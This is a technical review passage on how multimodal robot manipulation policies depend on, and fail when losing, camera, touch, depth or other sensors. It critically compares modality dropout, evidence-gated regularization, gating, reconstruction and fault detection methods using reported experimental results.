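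In *Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Representation Learning with Action Chunking Transformers for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), adding touch images directly raised average task completion from 30% to 42%. Training the encoders beforehand to match touch images with camera images raised it to 54%. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), touch raised average success from 16% to 24%, mainly by helping with the parts of the tasks where contact was critical.

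The tasks in Qin and colleagues' study probably involve contact much of the time, since the robot has to hold a tube or peg or keep pressing on a board, so their results are compatible with Chen's explanation that rare signals get lost. The experiment with pressure pads in an opaque bag fits that explanation less well. Touch mattered only after the gripper entered the bag, yet adding the pads to a jointly trained transformer raised success from 13 to 49 of 60 attempts. A brief signal can be hard to learn from, but whether it gets lost also depends on the network and the demonstrations.

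Chen and colleagues' simulated tests help separate the effects of their design choices, but they don't include touch sensing. The modalities are camera images, 3D points and features from a pretrained vision network, and the tasks include opening a box and a drawer.

| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Camera images alone | 54% |
| Concatenation | 56% |
| Feature-level mixture of experts | 57% |
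| Separate policies, equal weights | 61% |
| Separate policies, learned weights | 66% |

Equal weights still give half of the 10-point gain over concatenation, so keeping the policies separate may matter as much as learning how to weight them. If each method ran once on each of the 200 test configurations, the 5-point difference between learned and equal weights could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

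### Can the weights respond to a fault?

Chen and colleagues describe the gate inconsistently. Their formula makes the weights depend on the current state, and they say the policy adapts to context. But they also write that the weights are "learned during training and fixed at execution" and list the lack of adjustment over time as a limitation.

If the weights are fixed, the policy can't give less weight to a camera that has just failed. The vision policy would lose influence only if its proposals became more spread out, which may not happen when the input is unlike anything in its training data. If the weights do change, the gate could in principle reduce the camera's influence, but a misleading image could also cause the gate to assign the wrong weights.

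The importance analysis in the same study can't settle the question. Chen and colleagues added noise to one modality at a time during the marker task and measured how much the policy's action changed. For the first five steps, vision had far more influence than touch. After contact, the policy became much more sensitive to touch, while vision remained important. But influence can shift this way even with fixed weights. In the example with the bag, touch has almost full control at equal weights because the vision policy is so uncertain. The analysis also measures changes in action, not success, so vision's continuing influence inside the container could be useful or harmful.

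The test with a covered camera adds little evidence. Chen and colleagues put an opaque card over one of the two cameras during the spoon and marker tasks and report that success remained consistent. They give no success rates for this test and no results for the concatenated policy with the camera covered. The other camera still worked, so the test doesn't show what happens without vision. They report no equivalent test for a failed touch pad.

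Chen and colleagues do show that separately trained policies can work together. A vision policy and a touch policy, each with a fixed weight of 0.5, picked up the hidden marker when the vision policy alone failed. An engineer who knew that the touch pads had broken could presumably drop the touch policy and go back to vision alone, but they don't report testing that.

### When a useless camera decides the outcome

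A policy can also fail when the damaged sensor had nothing useful to report. Yang, Romeres and colleagues studied this in π0.5. They use the term *modality entanglement* for a mismatch between how much a policy depends on a sensor at a given moment and how much that sensor matters for the task. It takes two forms:

- *Nuisance sensitivity* means that a change in an uninformative sensor changes the policy's actions. For example, a robot may drive towards a target that its head camera sees clearly while its wrist cameras show only the floor. Objects placed in view of the wrist cameras alone can make it stall.
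- *Single-modality insufficiency* means that the policy can't continue with one informative sensor when the other informative ones fail. For example, a robot reaching into a shelf may stop when a board blocks its head camera, although its wrist camera still shows the target.

The researchers blame the first problem on uniform demonstrations, in which the floor may always have looked the same on the correct route.

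The tests of π0.5 covered 47 short skills from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household activities, with 20 runs of each skill per condition. Eleven skills involve navigation and 36 involve manipulation. Damage to a camera blacked out only part of its image, so these figures understate what a complete loss might do.

| Condition | Success of standard π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, all cameras clean | 12.5% |
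| Manipulation, one useless camera damaged | 9.4% |
| Manipulation, only one useful camera intact | 2.8% |
| Navigation, all cameras clean | 42.3% |
| Navigation, only the head camera intact | 15.5% |

The drop from 12.5% to 9.4% is small, given that variation between skills gives each figure a standard error of more than 3 points. The drop to 2.8% is clearer. With only one useful camera intact, the arm touched the object in 23% of runs, compared with 53% when every camera was clean. The uncertainty Yang, Romeres and colleagues report for the 2.8% is what would result if one of the 36 skills always succeeded and the other 35 always failed.

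Navigation provides the strongest evidence of nuisance sensitivity. Success fell by almost two thirds even though the head camera still showed the target. On recorded data, the same damage raised the error in the policy's actions by only 31%. Compounding errors may explain why this modest increase led to such a large drop in success.

The wrist cameras may not have been completely useless. The researchers judged usefulness by whether a camera showed the relevant object, but a view of the floor could also help a robot avoid obstacles. For navigation, their selection rule also required only one of the two wrist cameras to be useless, although they describe both that way. However, the version of π0.5 that they trained to ignore uninformative cameras succeeded in 37.3% of runs with the same damage and 40.9% without it. It did almost as well with much of the wrist images blacked out, so those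 images can't have held much useful information, even though they had strongly affected the outcome for the version without this training.

Other evidence suggests that π0.5 can rely heavily on its wrist camera. *FoveaVLA* (2026) found that the model put almost all of its image attention on the wrist view rather than the external view, so it could miss a target outside the wrist camera's view. π0.5 succeeded in every plain pick-and-place trial but in only 25% of trials with distracting objects. Attention shares don't prove that the wrist view controls the robot's actions, but they fit the navigation result.

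A wrist camera can also serve as a backup. In *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), the success rate of a policy with only a scene camera fell from 93.2% to 26.0% when the camera's viewpoint changed. The drop was nearly 50 points smaller for a version that also had a wrist camera. Masking the scene camera in policies that had both cameras lowered success by 14 points overall, but raised it on one group of tasks.

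### Training a policy to use the right camera

Yang, Romeres and colleagues developed Evidence-Gated Regularization (EGR) to reduce both forms of entanglement. It adds two penalties during training without changing the network's architecture or the computation needed to run it.

The method first gives every camera an *evidence score* for every frame. Let F be the share of the image that shows the object the robot has to handle, and let R be the share that shows the place or object it has to interact with, such as a bin. If F is above 0.001, the raw score is

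s = F + 0.3R

Otherwise R doesn't count, which prevents a large table from making a camera look useful when the object itself is out of view. Dividing each raw score by the highest one in the frame gives the evidence score E. Suppose the task is to put a can in a bin:

| Camera | Can (F) | Bin (R) | Raw score | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1% | 10% | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Right wrist | 5% | 0% | 0.05 | 1 |
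| Left wrist | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The score then determines which penalty applies to each camera:

- The *invariance loss* applies when E is below 0.2. It covers parts of that camera's image with noise and penalises any change in the policy's output. In the example, it teaches the policy to ignore the left wrist camera.
- The *sufficiency loss* applies when E is above 0.5. It damages every sensor except that one and penalises any change in the output. In the example, it teaches the policy to act on the head camera alone or the right wrist camera alone.

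Both penalties get stronger as the score moves further past its threshold, and neither applies between 0.2 and 0.5. If no camera shows the object, the method skips both. The total is

total loss = imitation loss + 0.2 × invariance loss + 0.1 × sufficiency loss

The imitation loss is essential because a policy that ignored all its sensors would make both penalties zero. To save computation, the method picks one camera per example for each penalty. With three cameras, this takes two extra passes through the network instead of six.

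For touch, the evidence score can record whether there is contact. That doesn't help when contact lasts throughout the task, so in those tasks the researchers compare the reading with a known pattern, such as the imprint of a crack.

#### What improved

With EGR, manipulation success rose from 12.5% to 16.4% on clean input, from 9.4% to 16.5% with the useless camera damaged, and from 2.8% to 6.1% with only one useful camera intact. The gains under damage were statistically significant, but the gain on clean input fell just short of significance (p = 0.065).

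Damaging the useless camera no longer lowered success, so EGR seems to have largely removed nuisance sensitivity in these skills. It was less effective against single-modality insufficiency. With only one useful camera left, the policy kept 37% of its clean score, compared with 22% for standard π0.5, but still failed in about 15 of every 16 runs. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because two views can show depth that one view can't. The study doesn't include a policy trained on only the remaining camera, which would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

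Success rates were much higher on real robots. The first robot had two arms and three cameras, and its four tasks included stacking bowls.

| Condition | Standard π0.5 | With EGR |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras clean | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Useless camera damaged | 21 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Only one useful camera intact | 10 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Unfamiliar object in view | 12 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

The differences in the last three rows are all significant (p < 0.001).

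The second robot had one arm, one camera and two touch sensors, and it had to find a serial code on a pencil or a crack in a board by touch. Only the right touch sensor provided useful information. When the researchers corrupted the data from the camera and the other touch sensor, the standard policy's successes fell from 18 to 8 out of 20, while the EGR policy's went from 17 to 18. The standard policy therefore depended on the two sensors that provided no useful information.

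These gains depend on labels that ordinary demonstrations don't include. Someone has to specify which objects matter for each task, and software has to mark those objects in every training frame. The simulator supplies the outlines automatically. For the real robots, people drew or prompted boxes around the objects, and image-segmentation software then traced them. The robot doesn't need these labels while it works.

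The size of an object in the image is also only a rough guide to how useful the view is. A small glimpse of the gripper's contact point may be more informative than a large view of the object's far side. Because the score is relative, a camera can get the maximum of 1 when the object fills just over 0.1% of its image, as long as the other cameras show even less. The sufficiency loss then trains the policy to act on that view alone, even if the view shows too little to choose the right action. Yang, Romeres and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't cover tasks such as turning an object within the hand, where nobody can specify the relevant signal in advance.

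## Does training with sensors removed cure the dependence?

Training a network with some of its sensors removed can keep it from collapsing when the same sensors later go missing in the same way. It helps much less with other faults, and few researchers have tested it on real robots. The standard method, *modality dropout*, removes whole modalities at random during training so that the network learns to work without them.

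### How modality dropout works

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, developed an early version for recognising Italian hand gestures. Their system had four streams: video of each hand, the positions of the person's joints, and sound. They trained it in four steps:

1. Train a separate network on each stream until it can classify gestures by itself.
2. Join the networks with shared layers, which at first simply average the separate predictions.
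3. Let the shared layers learn connections between the streams. For each training example, replace each stream with zeros with a probability of 10%, independently of the others.
4. Compare the prediction with the correct gesture and adjust the weights as usual, whichever streams are present.

With four streams, about 66% of the examples are complete, 29% lack one stream and 5% lack two or more. Ideally, every training step would cover all 16 combinations of present and missing streams, but sampling one at a time takes much less computation.

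When the strongest stream is removed from a training example, the error is large again, and training can reduce it only through the other encoders. Each stream therefore has to carry information that the network can use without the others.

The table shows accuracy on gesture clips, in percent.

| Missing stream | Without ModDrop | With ModDrop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Joint positions | 38.4 | 92.8 |
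| Sound | 84.1 | 92.6 |
| Video of both hands | 53.1 | 73.3 |

The model without ModDrop also started from separately trained networks, yet it still fell to 38.4% when the joint positions were removed. Training each stream well on its own first was therefore not enough to prevent the dependence. The 92.8% is probably optimistic for a real failure, because the system also uses the joint positions to crop the video around the hands, so a broken joint tracker would degrade the video streams too.

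### What changes in the weights

The earlier example with two sensors that carry the same information, v = 3x and t = x, shows what dropout changes. On clean data, every pair of weights with 3a + b = 1 was perfect, and ordinary training stopped at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Now suppose that training removes each sensor independently with probability q. Let A = 3a and B = b be the shares of x that the two sensors supply. If x² averages 1, the mean squared error is

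(1 − q)²(1 − A − B)² + q(1 − q)(1 − A)² + q(1 − q)(1 − B)² + q²

The four terms stand for both sensors present, only v present, only t present, and neither. This error is smallest only when the shares are A = B = 1/(2 − q), so the larger scale of v no longer determines the result.

| Training | Output with both sensors | Output without v | Output without t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00x | 0.10x | 0.90x |
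| Dropout, q = 10% | 1.05x | 0.53x | 0.53x |
| Dropout, q = 50% | 1.33x | 0.67x | 0.67x |

Dropout makes losing v much less harmful, but the output with both sensors is now slightly too large, and losing t, which hardly mattered before, removes almost half of the signal. A linear model can't avoid this trade-off because it can't raise the weight of one sensor when the other disappears. A nonlinear network can, if it detects which sensor is missing. It could then use v/3 when t is missing, t when v is missing, and the average of v/3 and t otherwise, which gives x every time.

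A model that has learned to use its second sensor is also more exposed to that sensor's faults. With the new weights and q at 10%, an error of 1 in v shifts the output by 0.18 instead of 0.30, but an error of 1 in t shifts it by 0.53 instead of 0.10.

### What dropout costs

Training with sensors removed often lowers accuracy on clean data only slightly. ModDrop did not lower it at all, and the driving detectors' accuracy varied by less than a point across removal rates. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), policies trained with sensor dropout learned faster but ended up performing slightly worse than those trained without it. The policy trained without sensor dropout did poorly when some of its sensors failed.

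A more serious limitation is that the network learns to handle the kind of removal it was trained on. Neverova and colleagues also tested their gesture models with heavy speckle noise in one stream, which was not part of either model's training. Without ModDrop, removing the joint positions lowered accuracy by 58.4 percentage points, and adding noise to them lowered it by 3.5. ModDrop reduced the loss from removal by 93% but the loss from noise by only 27%. The noise was fairly harmless even without ModDrop, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a more damaging false signal.

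Adding noise to a sensor during training, instead of removing it, can teach a policy to ignore that sensor. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes a simulated walking policy that did this when trained with random noise on one sensor. Ignoring the sensor made the policy more robust because the sensor was uninformative anyway. It would be harmful if the robot needed the sensor and the noise was only occasional.

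Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, found something similar with depth cameras, which measure the distance at each pixel but often leave holes. They trained simulated robot arms to pick up or stack cubes using colour images, depth, and a mask marking pixels with no depth reading. On the picking task, complete depth with realistic noise raised success by about 10 percentage points over colour alone. When training included marked holes in about 16% of the wrist camera's pixels, the benefit disappeared.

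The policies had mostly stopped using depth. Giving them the depth map from a different scene changed their success by at most 2.4 points. Removing the holes after training also had little effect, changing success by at most 4.1 points in any of 26 tests.

Training on complete depth data was risky too. When holes appeared only after training, two of the three kinds of picking policy did 14 and 27 points worse than policies that had never had depth. So a network can learn to ignore a sensor if it is trained with the fault, but without that training it can come to depend on data that will be missing in use.

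Modality dropout may avoid the first outcome because it also removes the sensors that the network would otherwise fall back on. In the depth experiment, the colour images were always available, so the policies never had to use the remaining depth data. Rasool and colleagues didn't test whether occasionally removing the colour images would have changed this.

### Dropping the modality with the most attention

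Random dropout treats all modalities alike, even if the network relies almost entirely on one. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) try to remove the modality that currently dominates. They tested this method, Targeted Modality Dropout (TMD), on a two-armed robot that used three cameras, a written instruction and readings of the current in its motors. The current gives some indication of contact, because a motor draws more when the arm pushes against something.

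TMD estimates dependence from the attention in the part of the policy that generates actions. The share of modality m is

p_m = attention to the tokens of m / attention to all tokens

after averaging over the network's layers and attention heads. Each training step then works like this:

1. Take the modality that had the largest share at the previous step.
2. In each training example, set all of that modality's tokens to zero with probability ρ.
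3. Run the policy on these examples and compute the new shares.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error in the actions, with a small reward for evenly spread attention.

The reward in step 4 is an *entropy* term:

total loss = action loss − 0.001 × H, where H = −Σ p_m log p_m

H is highest, about 1.10, when the three modalities have equal shares. If vision had 95% and the other two split the rest, H would be about 0.23.

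The dropout probability ρ starts at zero and reaches 0.6 after 60,000 of the 300,000 training steps. It falls back to zero over the last 60,000 steps, so the policy finishes training with every modality present.

#### Results on the robot

The researchers compared TMD with ordinary training and with a control that dropped a randomly chosen modality and had no entropy term. In the vision-loss test, all three cameras had a 10% chance of cutting out together each time the policy planned its next chunk of actions. In a task of 30 chunks, the robot loses vision three times on average and has a 4% chance of never losing it.

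These are the successes in five trials per task:

| Task | Ordinary, all sensors | Ordinary, vision loss | TMD, all sensors | TMD, vision loss | Random control, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle up | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Put paper in a bin | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
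| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

Under vision loss, the difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to attribute to chance if the trials are independent (p < 0.001, Fisher's exact test). But nine of TMD's 13 extra successes came from the bottle and plug tasks. TMD did better on five of the six tasks and tied on the other, and a test that counts only which method did better on each task gives p = 0.06. The evidence that TMD helps on these six tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would help on new ones.

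With all sensors working, TMD failed to grasp the zipper's pull tab in all five of its attempts to close the zipper, while the ordinary policy closed it in three of five. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but a policy trained to rely less on vision might well have trouble with precise grasps. Shikada and colleagues mention this possibility but say their observations don't establish it.

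#### What made TMD work?

The comparison with random dropout can't show that targeting was responsible. The entropy term alone had already evened out the attention shares before any dropout began, to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the motor currents. TMD then chose vision in 51% of the steps with dropout, the motor currents in 45% and language in 5%, so it nearly alternated between vision and the currents. At the peak rate, TMD removed the language instruction from about 3% of the examples on average, compared with about 20% for the random control.

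The random control did puzzlingly badly, succeeding in only 4 of 30 trials with every sensor working, even though its dropout probability also fell gradually to zero by the end of training. By then, vision had 95% of its attention. The ordinary policy also concentrated its attention on vision but succeeded 14 times, so uneven attention alone can't explain the control's poor result. Because of that result, the researchers never tested the control under vision loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection random dropout gives. A fair comparison would need two more policies, one with targeting but no entropy term and one with random dropout and the entropy term.

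The vision-loss test also used the same fault that TMD was trained on. In both training and testing, the researchers set the image tokens to zero after the encoder. An image from a covered lens, or a frozen image, would instead pass through the encoder and produce tokens that look like real data. The ordinary policy had never been trained on zero tokens, so its fall from 14 to 2 reflects the unfamiliar input as well as the lost information.

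TMD probably makes the robot do less damage until the picture returns, rather than enabling it to work blind. Without images, the policy has only the instruction and the motor currents, which can't locate a bottle on a table. The measured movements fit this explanation. When a chunk planned without vision arrived, the commanded action jumped by an average of 0.039 for the ordinary policy and 0.022 for TMD, in arbitrary units. For chunks planned with vision, the averages were 0.012 and 0.010. Shikada and colleagues didn't test a lasting loss of vision, such as a broken camera cable would cause.

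TMD has a practical advantage over Evidence-Gated Regularization because it needs only the attention weights, not labels showing which camera sees the relevant object. However, a high attention share doesn't prove that a modality controls the actions.

### Balancing the gradients

Gradient balancing keeps every input and addresses the cause of dominance by slowing down the modality that learns fastest so that the others can catch up. The version by Rakib and Bagavathi first trains a separate teacher network on each modality. During joint training, it ranks the modalities by their teachers' confidence in the right answer. At first it updates only the encoder of the least confident modality, by setting the other encoders' gradients to zero. After each of the weaker modalities has been trained this way, all the encoders train together.

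In the example with v = 3x and t = x, holding back v until t has removed the whole error would only make t the dominant sensor instead, because b would reach 1 and no error would be left to train v's weight. Rakib and Bagavathi counter this with extra loss terms that pull each encoder's features towards those of its teacher. These terms keep training an encoder even when the joint error is small.

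*Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies, in percent, for several balancing methods on CREMA-D, the emotion recordings in which audio tends to suppress video.

| Balancing method | Audio alone | Video alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGM-GE | 57.8 | 40.1 | 68.8 |
| AGM | 56.4 | 43.5 | 69.6 |
| MMPareto | 59.4 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| DGL | 62.2 | 70.3 | 77.7 |

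The first three methods score nearly the same when both inputs are present, but video alone reaches 40% with one and 61% with another. The combined scores therefore don't show a large difference in how useful video could be as a backup. Even a good video score doesn't guarantee that the fused model will use video well when the sound is missing or false, because balancing doesn't train the network on either case.

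Xia and colleagues argue that balanced gradients don't determine how the features of different modalities relate to each other. Their method pulls the features of two modalities together with a penalty of (d − τ)², which applies only when the distance d between them exceeds a tolerance τ. A second term keeps the features of each modality from bunching up.

This method has been tested with sensors missing, on the task of identifying human activities from radar, WiFi signals and radio tags. In one of the two systems modified to use it, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 95.0% with all three sensors, and from 74.6% to 80.8% without radar. Losing radar therefore lowered accuracy by 15.9 points before the change and 14.2 after it. In the other system, the drop grew from 22.6 to 23.1 points. The method improved accuracy in both systems, with and without radar, but their dependence on radar changed little.

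### Masked pretraining

Another approach, *masked pretraining*, hides part of the sensor data and trains the network to reconstruct it from the rest before training it on any particular task. This needs no labels, so it can use long recordings.

Bisulco, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OctoSense*, pretrained such a network on driving data from a colour camera, a LiDAR, an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. They hid a random share of the data from each camera and the LiDAR, sometimes nearly all of it from one or more sensors. The network then has to infer, for example, the LiDAR measurements from the camera data. After pretraining, they trained small output networks for each task on the resulting features. They call the design "late fusion", although it combines features in a shared encoder rather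 than combining finished predictions.

They then tested the network with whole sensors removed. The table gives some of the daytime results. Depth error is the error in estimated distances, and translation error is the error in the car's estimated movement. The segmentation score measures how well the network outlines and labels parts of the image, and higher is better.

| Available sensors | Depth error (m) | Translation error (m) | Segmentation score |
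|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.73 | 0.06 | 0.411 |
| All but the colour camera | 4.70 | 0.06 | 0.366 |
| All but LiDAR | 6.74 | 0.73 | 0.351 |
| Colour camera only | 7.20 | 0.83 | 0.310 |
| Colour camera only, separate network | 7.41 | 0.76 | 0.327 |

LiDAR is still dominant. Without it, the translation error grows to about 12 times its normal size, while losing the colour camera makes no difference to that task. But the network makes reasonable use of the sensors that remain. With only its colour camera, it does about as well as a separate network pretrained on colour video alone. Many of the driving detectors that found nothing without LiDAR did worse than a network trained only on the remaining sensor.

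Part of LiDAR's importance comes from the test, because Bisulco and colleagues computed the correct depth and movement from LiDAR measurements. They also didn't train a version that kept every sensor throughout pretraining, so it isn't clear how much of the resilience comes from masking whole sensors.

The network was also tested on recordings with real faults, including sun glare and lost data packets. Its depth error was 4.77 m, almost the same as in ordinary daytime driving. This is better evidence about real conditions than zeroed inputs alone, although the sensors may not have failed completely in these recordings. It still wasn't a closed-loop test, because the network never controlled the car.

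### Filling in the missing stream

A system can also try to reconstruct the missing data, rather than train a network to work without a sensor. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) does this with a library of demonstrations. The simulated robot has a camera facing the scene, a camera on the hand and a written instruction. If one camera is missing, the method, RL4IL, searches the library for demonstrations that resemble the current situation in the remaining inputs. It then blends the features that the missing camera produced in those demonstrations and uses the result in place of the real features.

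Once the gap is filled, RL4IL selects a suitable demonstration and replays its recorded actions. It succeeded in 54–73% of runs without the scene camera and 44–71% without the hand camera, depending on the task group. No other method exceeded 30%.

One of those other methods, a policy trained with modality dropout, succeeded in at most 4% of runs in any condition. In five of the six conditions, it did worse than the same kind of policy trained without dropout. This suggests that dropout doesn't always work, but Ismkhan and Bouchahcia don't report how the policies performed with both cameras working, so the dropout policy may have performed poorly even then.

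RL4IL's success may also be weak evidence that the reconstruction works. The instruction was never missing, and it already identifies the task. If the objects started in similar places, a robot might often succeed by replaying any demonstration of the right task. Testing that simpler method would show how much the reconstructed camera features add.

RL4IL chooses its actions from the first observation and then replays them without using new observations, so a camera that fails partway through can't affect what the robot does. But the robot also can't respond if an object slips, even when both cameras work.

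Reconstruction works best when good data surround the gap. In their experiments with depth cameras, Rasool and colleagues filled each hole in the depth image from the nearest valid pixel and marked the result as valid. This restored most of the benefit of depth on the picking task, with gains of 7 to 11 percentage points over colour alone. Filling the holes but still marking them as missing didn't help, because the policies still didn't use depth. In MuteBench, reconstruction also helped with gaps within an electrocardiogram lead, but not when a whole lead was missing.

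Marking a guess as valid hides the error when the guess is wrong. Rasool and colleagues note that on a real camera, the filling could put invented depth on the object the robot is about to grasp. RL4IL has a related weakness because it starts its reconstruction only when a camera is known to be missing. If the camera delivered a frozen image instead, RL4IL would use that image as valid input when choosing the demonstration.

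## Can a robot tell while it works that a sensor has gone bad?

A robot can often detect a bad sensor if the fault makes its data look unusual or conflict with the other sensors or with what the robot expected to sense next. It can miss false data that look normal and agree with everything else. Training on clean data doesn't teach a gate to recognize a bad sensor, even though a gate seems well suited to the task because it already sets each sensor's weight for the current input.

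### Why clean data can't teach a gate about faults

Training changes a gate only in ways that reduce the error on the training examples. Suppose a gate sets the camera's weight from the sharpness of the image, q:

camera weight = 1 / (1 + e^−(kq + c))

Every training image is sharp, so q is always 1, and the best camera weight for these images is 0.88. Any k and c that add up to 2 give this weight.

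| k | c | Camera weight, sharp image (q = 1) | Camera weight, blurred image (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

All three gates have the same training error. When the image blurs, one gate lowers the camera's weight, one doesn't react, and one relies on the camera even more. The network's random starting weights largely determine which gate training produces. If the training data included blurred images, the gates would have different training errors.

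### A camera and a sonar under water

Alam tested this in a single-author preprint from August 2026, using a relatively small subset of UMOD, a collection of 4,000 pairs of camera and sonar images. A remotely operated vehicle recorded the images in a 7 by 6 by 5 metre testing pool. The task was to recognise five kinds of object.

Alam darkened the camera images, weakened their colours (red most of all), added haze and blurred them, all at once, at five levels from clean to extreme. The sonar images stayed the same. One pretrained network, DINOv2, turned each camera image into 384 numbers, and another turned each sonar image into 512. Alam trained only the layers after these two networks.

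Fixed fusion concatenated the two sets of features. The gated models first converted them to the same length and then added them up with weights from a gate:

fused features = (camera weight × camera features) + (sonar weight × sonar features)

Two gated models had the same design but different training. The clean-trained gate saw only clean images, while the degradation-aware gate saw every training object at all five levels. Neither received the level as an input.

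The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of correct answers over the five classes. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Level | Camera only | Sonar only | Fixed fusion | Clean-trained gate | Degradation-aware gate | Its sonar weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.358 | 0.646 | 0.621 | 0.634 | 14.2% |
| Mild | 0.650 | 0.358 | 0.714 | 0.661 | 0.674 | 13.6% |
| Moderate | 0.610 | 0.358 | 0.615 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 17.1% |
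| Severe | 0.495 | 0.358 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.644 | 29.1% |
| Extreme | 0.461 | 0.358 | 0.434 | 0.375 | 0.615 | 41.3% |

At the extreme level of degradation, fixed fusion and the clean-trained gate both did worse than the camera alone, even though the sonar was unaffected. The degradation-aware gate performed almost as well as it did on clean data and gave the sonar nearly three times the weight it had there.

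The benefit also depended on the kind of damage. With extreme haze alone, the degradation-aware model scored 0.564 and the camera-only model 0.467. With extreme blur, the scores were 0.714 and 0.619. Both models scored 0.730 when only the colours were weakened. This pattern makes sense if the sonar mainly replaces lost information about shape.

#### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

Comparing the two gates shows that training on degraded images helped, but it doesn't show that the shift in weights was responsible. The projection layers and the final classifier also learned from degraded images, so they may have become better at reading them. Alam doesn't describe a camera-only or fixed-fusion model trained the same way. Another useful test would be to hold the sonar weight at 14.2% in the finished model, much as Zhang and colleagues replaced TrustGate's output in their driving detector.

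The test set also seems to have been very small. At the extreme level, the degradation-aware model corrected eight of the camera-only model's mistakes. If all five classes were equally common, a gain of 0.154 from at most eight objects would mean the test set had at most about 52. Alam doesn't report how many objects the camera-only model got right and the degradation-aware model got wrong. If there were none, the difference would be significant (p = 0.008), but if there were three, it would not be (p = 0.23). The clean-trained gate scored 0.08 higher on moderately degraded images than on clean ones, which also suggests chance had a large effect.

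Alam cropped each object from the image using the correct box from the dataset's labels, but a robot would have to find the object first. When Alam tested an ordinary camera detector on the same degradations, its mean average precision fell from 0.702 on clean images to 0.028 at the extreme level. It found about 2% of the objects at that level, so a robot in such water would rarely have a crop to classify. The sonar features came from the whole frame, so they may also have revealed which part of the pool the vehicle was in rather than what the object was.

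Training and testing used the same kind of simulated damage, so the results don't show how the gate would respond to naturally murky water, a frozen image or a faulty sonar.

### A gate that barely adapts

Brenner, Reyes and colleagues, in *GatedFusion-Net*, found that a gate may adapt very little when a sensor disappears. Their network labels every pixel in images of fruit, vegetables and household objects from the MM5 dataset. It combines colour images with depth and infrared data, then adds thermal and ultraviolet features through two gates:

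fused features = base + (thermal gate × thermal features) + (ultraviolet gate × ultraviolet features)

Each gate uses a sigmoid function to produce a number between 0 and 1 for every location. Unlike softmax weights, the two numbers don't have to add up to 1, so both gates can close at once. The base features, which come from the colour camera, have no gate, so the network can't reduce their influence when that camera breaks. They are also an input to both gates, so a fault in the colour camera can change how much thermal and ultraviolet data the network uses.

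The best version reached a mean IoU of 88.3% (the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes). Removing an input from the trained network lowered the score by 83.4% for colour, 63.3% for thermal, 56.5% for the depth and infrared data, and 30.1% for ultraviolet. Brenner and colleagues concluded that the gates worked mainly as static weights that depended on the lighting, rather than adapting to sensor loss.

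Networks trained without one of the inputs show how much of this loss was avoidable. If the percentages are relative to the best score, the network trained on all inputs scored about 62% when ultraviolet data were removed, while a network trained without them scored 86.6%. Removing thermal data left the full network with about 32%, compared with 81.9% for a network trained without them. Ultraviolet data therefore added only 1.7 percentage points to the clean score, but the network lost almost a third of its score when they were removed.

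### Is the reading unusual?

A separate fault detector can check whether the features lie within their normal range. One way to do this is to use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a set of features z lies from its average μ, taking into account how the features normally vary together:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features on clean data. An engineer could set the check to report a fault when the distance d exceeds the 95th percentile of distances on clean data.

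Suppose a camera feature and a touch feature each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the features are Gaussian, the threshold is about 2.4. A reading of 2 from both sensors has a distance of 2.1 and passes. A reading of 2 from the camera and −2 from touch has a distance of 8.9 and fails, although each reading is normal by itself. The check can detect a conflict between two plausible readings, but it can't identify which sensor is wrong.

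By construction, this threshold also flags 5% of clean readings, which is 1.5 false alarms a second at 30 readings a second. Requiring three flagged readings in a row would reduce this to about one every four minutes if the readings were independent, but neighbouring camera frames seldom are. When faults are rare, most alarms would be false even if the detector caught 95% of faulty readings. If one reading in 1,000 were faulty, only 1.9% of the flagged readings would be faulty.

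A stable encoder can also make faults harder to find. Altinses and Schwung (2025), in *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders*, study networks that compress data from several sensors into shared features and then reconstruct the original data. They analyse stability through the *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how far a function's output can move when its input changes:

change in output ≤ L × change in input

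A small L limits how much a fault disturbs the later layers. But it also keeps the faulty features closer to their normal range, so an alarm based on distance may miss the fault.

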